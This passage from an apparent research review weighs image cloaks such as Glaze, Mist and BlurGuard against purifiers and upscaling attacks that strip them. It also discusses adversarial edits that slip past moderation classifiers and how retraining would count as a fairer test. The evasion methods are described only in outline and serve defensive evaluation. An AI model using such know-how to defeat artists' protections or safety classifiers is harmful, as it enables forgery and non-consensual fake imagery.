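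These are good objections, and later work has addressed some of them. Hönig and colleagues included living artists and used human judges, but the style result that Pleimling and colleagues reported for Mist is open to the same criticism. Shan and colleagues also doubted whether ordinary online workers can judge an imitation, and that objection still applies to the study by Hönig and colleagues.

Which styles are vulnerable depends on the attack. In 2023 the team reported that IMPRESS failed on smooth, realistic painting, and in 2024 that Noisy Upscaling worked best on smooth, flat art. Both can be true, since IMPRESS has to recover the exact smooth surface, while the generative model in Noisy Upscaling can invent one. But a forger can use whichever method suits the artist's style, so the weaknesses of individual attacks protect the artist less than they seem to.

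### Spam filters and raised costs

The deeper disagreement is over whether an imperfect tool is worth having. The Glaze team reads Hönig and colleagues as arguing that such a tool is worse than nothing. The team compares Glaze to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although none guarantees permanent protection. It also argues that artists are being harmed now and understand that they will have to keep updating the tool and re-cloaking their pictures.

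The comparison with spam filters only partly holds. An improved filter applies to all future mail, but an improved cloak does not protect copies that a forger has already saved. Cloaking new work still helps artists whose style is changing or who have little online. But Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 works per artist, and many professionals have posted far more than that with an older cloak or none.

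Whether the tool helps on balance depends on two quantities. Suppose a cloak stops a share b of the misuse that would otherwise happen, and that trusting it leads people to post a share g more pictures. If misuse grows in proportion to the number of pictures, people end up worse off when

g > b / (1 − b)

A cloak that stops half of all misuse does net harm only if it leads people to post more than twice as much. If it stops only a tenth, the threshold is about 11% more posting. Neither side has measured how much misuse cloaks stop or how much more people post because of them.

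Trusting a cloak probably doesn't lead working artists to post much more, because they have to show their work to sell it. That favours the Glaze team's view that imperfect protection is worth having. The false-security argument is much stronger for someone who would otherwise keep her face offline. Current editors need only one photo, so if she posts one because she trusts the cloak, that could create the whole risk.

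The Glaze website calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and a stopgap until law and regulation catch up. It says the team keeps the code closed to make adaptive attacks harder. It also says that taking a screenshot of a picture, resizing it or compressing it won't break Glaze, but the portrait study doesn't test this claim because it did not include Glaze. Kim, Nam and colleagues are similarly modest about BlurGuard, saying that it may make AI editing harder but stops helping once an unprotected copy is public.

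Protecting a photo takes more computing time than removing the protection. Abdel Magid and colleagues' cloak takes 11 to 13 minutes per photo, while the purifier in the portrait study takes 1.3 seconds and the one by Zhao, Zhai and colleagues takes about a minute. The timings come from different hardware, and neither team tried its purifier on that cloak, but the difference is large enough that removal time would not deter anyone.

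The effort of removing a cloak might deter people. A casual user has to notice that something is wrong with the photo, find a purifier and learn to run it. Many of the people who misused Grok typed one simple request, and some of them would presumably have stopped at the first failure. This deterrent depends more on how the cloak holds up in everyday use than on how it holds up against the strongest purifier. If a platform's own compression strips the cloak, or the user happens to open an editor that the cloak doesn't affect, the user has no extra work to do. Researchers could measure the deterrent by giving ordinary volunteers cloaked photos and harmless editing tasks and counting how many give up.

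Shan and colleagues suggest that a cloak might also help artists legally. US copyright law forbids circumventing measures that control access to a protected work, and a cloak might count as such a measure, or at least as a clear statement that the artist has opted out of training. They present this as an open legal question. If courts agreed, even a weak cloak could help an artist against a company, though it would do little against an anonymous forger.

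### When the defender can update

Studies of attacks on moderation should meet the same standards, but they do not fully meet them. Alecci and colleagues had a control and a limit on damage but no human judges, while Li and colleagues had human annotators but no control. Most of these studies also keep the classifier fixed, although a platform that discovers an attack will respond to it.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters a picture to fool a model already in use has the advantage of moving second, because the model's owner has committed to a defence and the attacker can adapt to it. A platform can gain the advantage after the upload by retraining its classifier and rescanning the picture. The uploader's single alteration then has to fool every later model, as an artist's cloak on a painting does.

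Suppose 20,000 edited images get past a classifier, as in the earlier example, and a week later a retrained classifier catches 15,000 of them, which the platform removes. The removals help, but people have had a week to view and save the images, and a woman whose fake nude was among them may already have suffered most of the harm. An attack's success rate on the day of upload can therefore make the attack seem longer-lasting than it is, but may still describe the damage fairly well.

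A fair test of a moderation defence would include at least one more round, in which the researchers retrain the classifier on the attack, report the new false alarms, and let the attacker try again against the new version. Li and colleagues retrained a model and reported its false alarms, but they tested it only on images of the kind it had trained on, not on a new attack.

Classifiers are worth having even though they miss some harmful images. A filter that catches 80% of harmful uploads spares people most of what they would otherwise see, and few users post more recklessly because it exists. Labels, however, can create a false sense of security. If a platform labels most AI-made pictures, people may be more likely to take an unlabeled one as genuine, including one whose watermark someone has removed.
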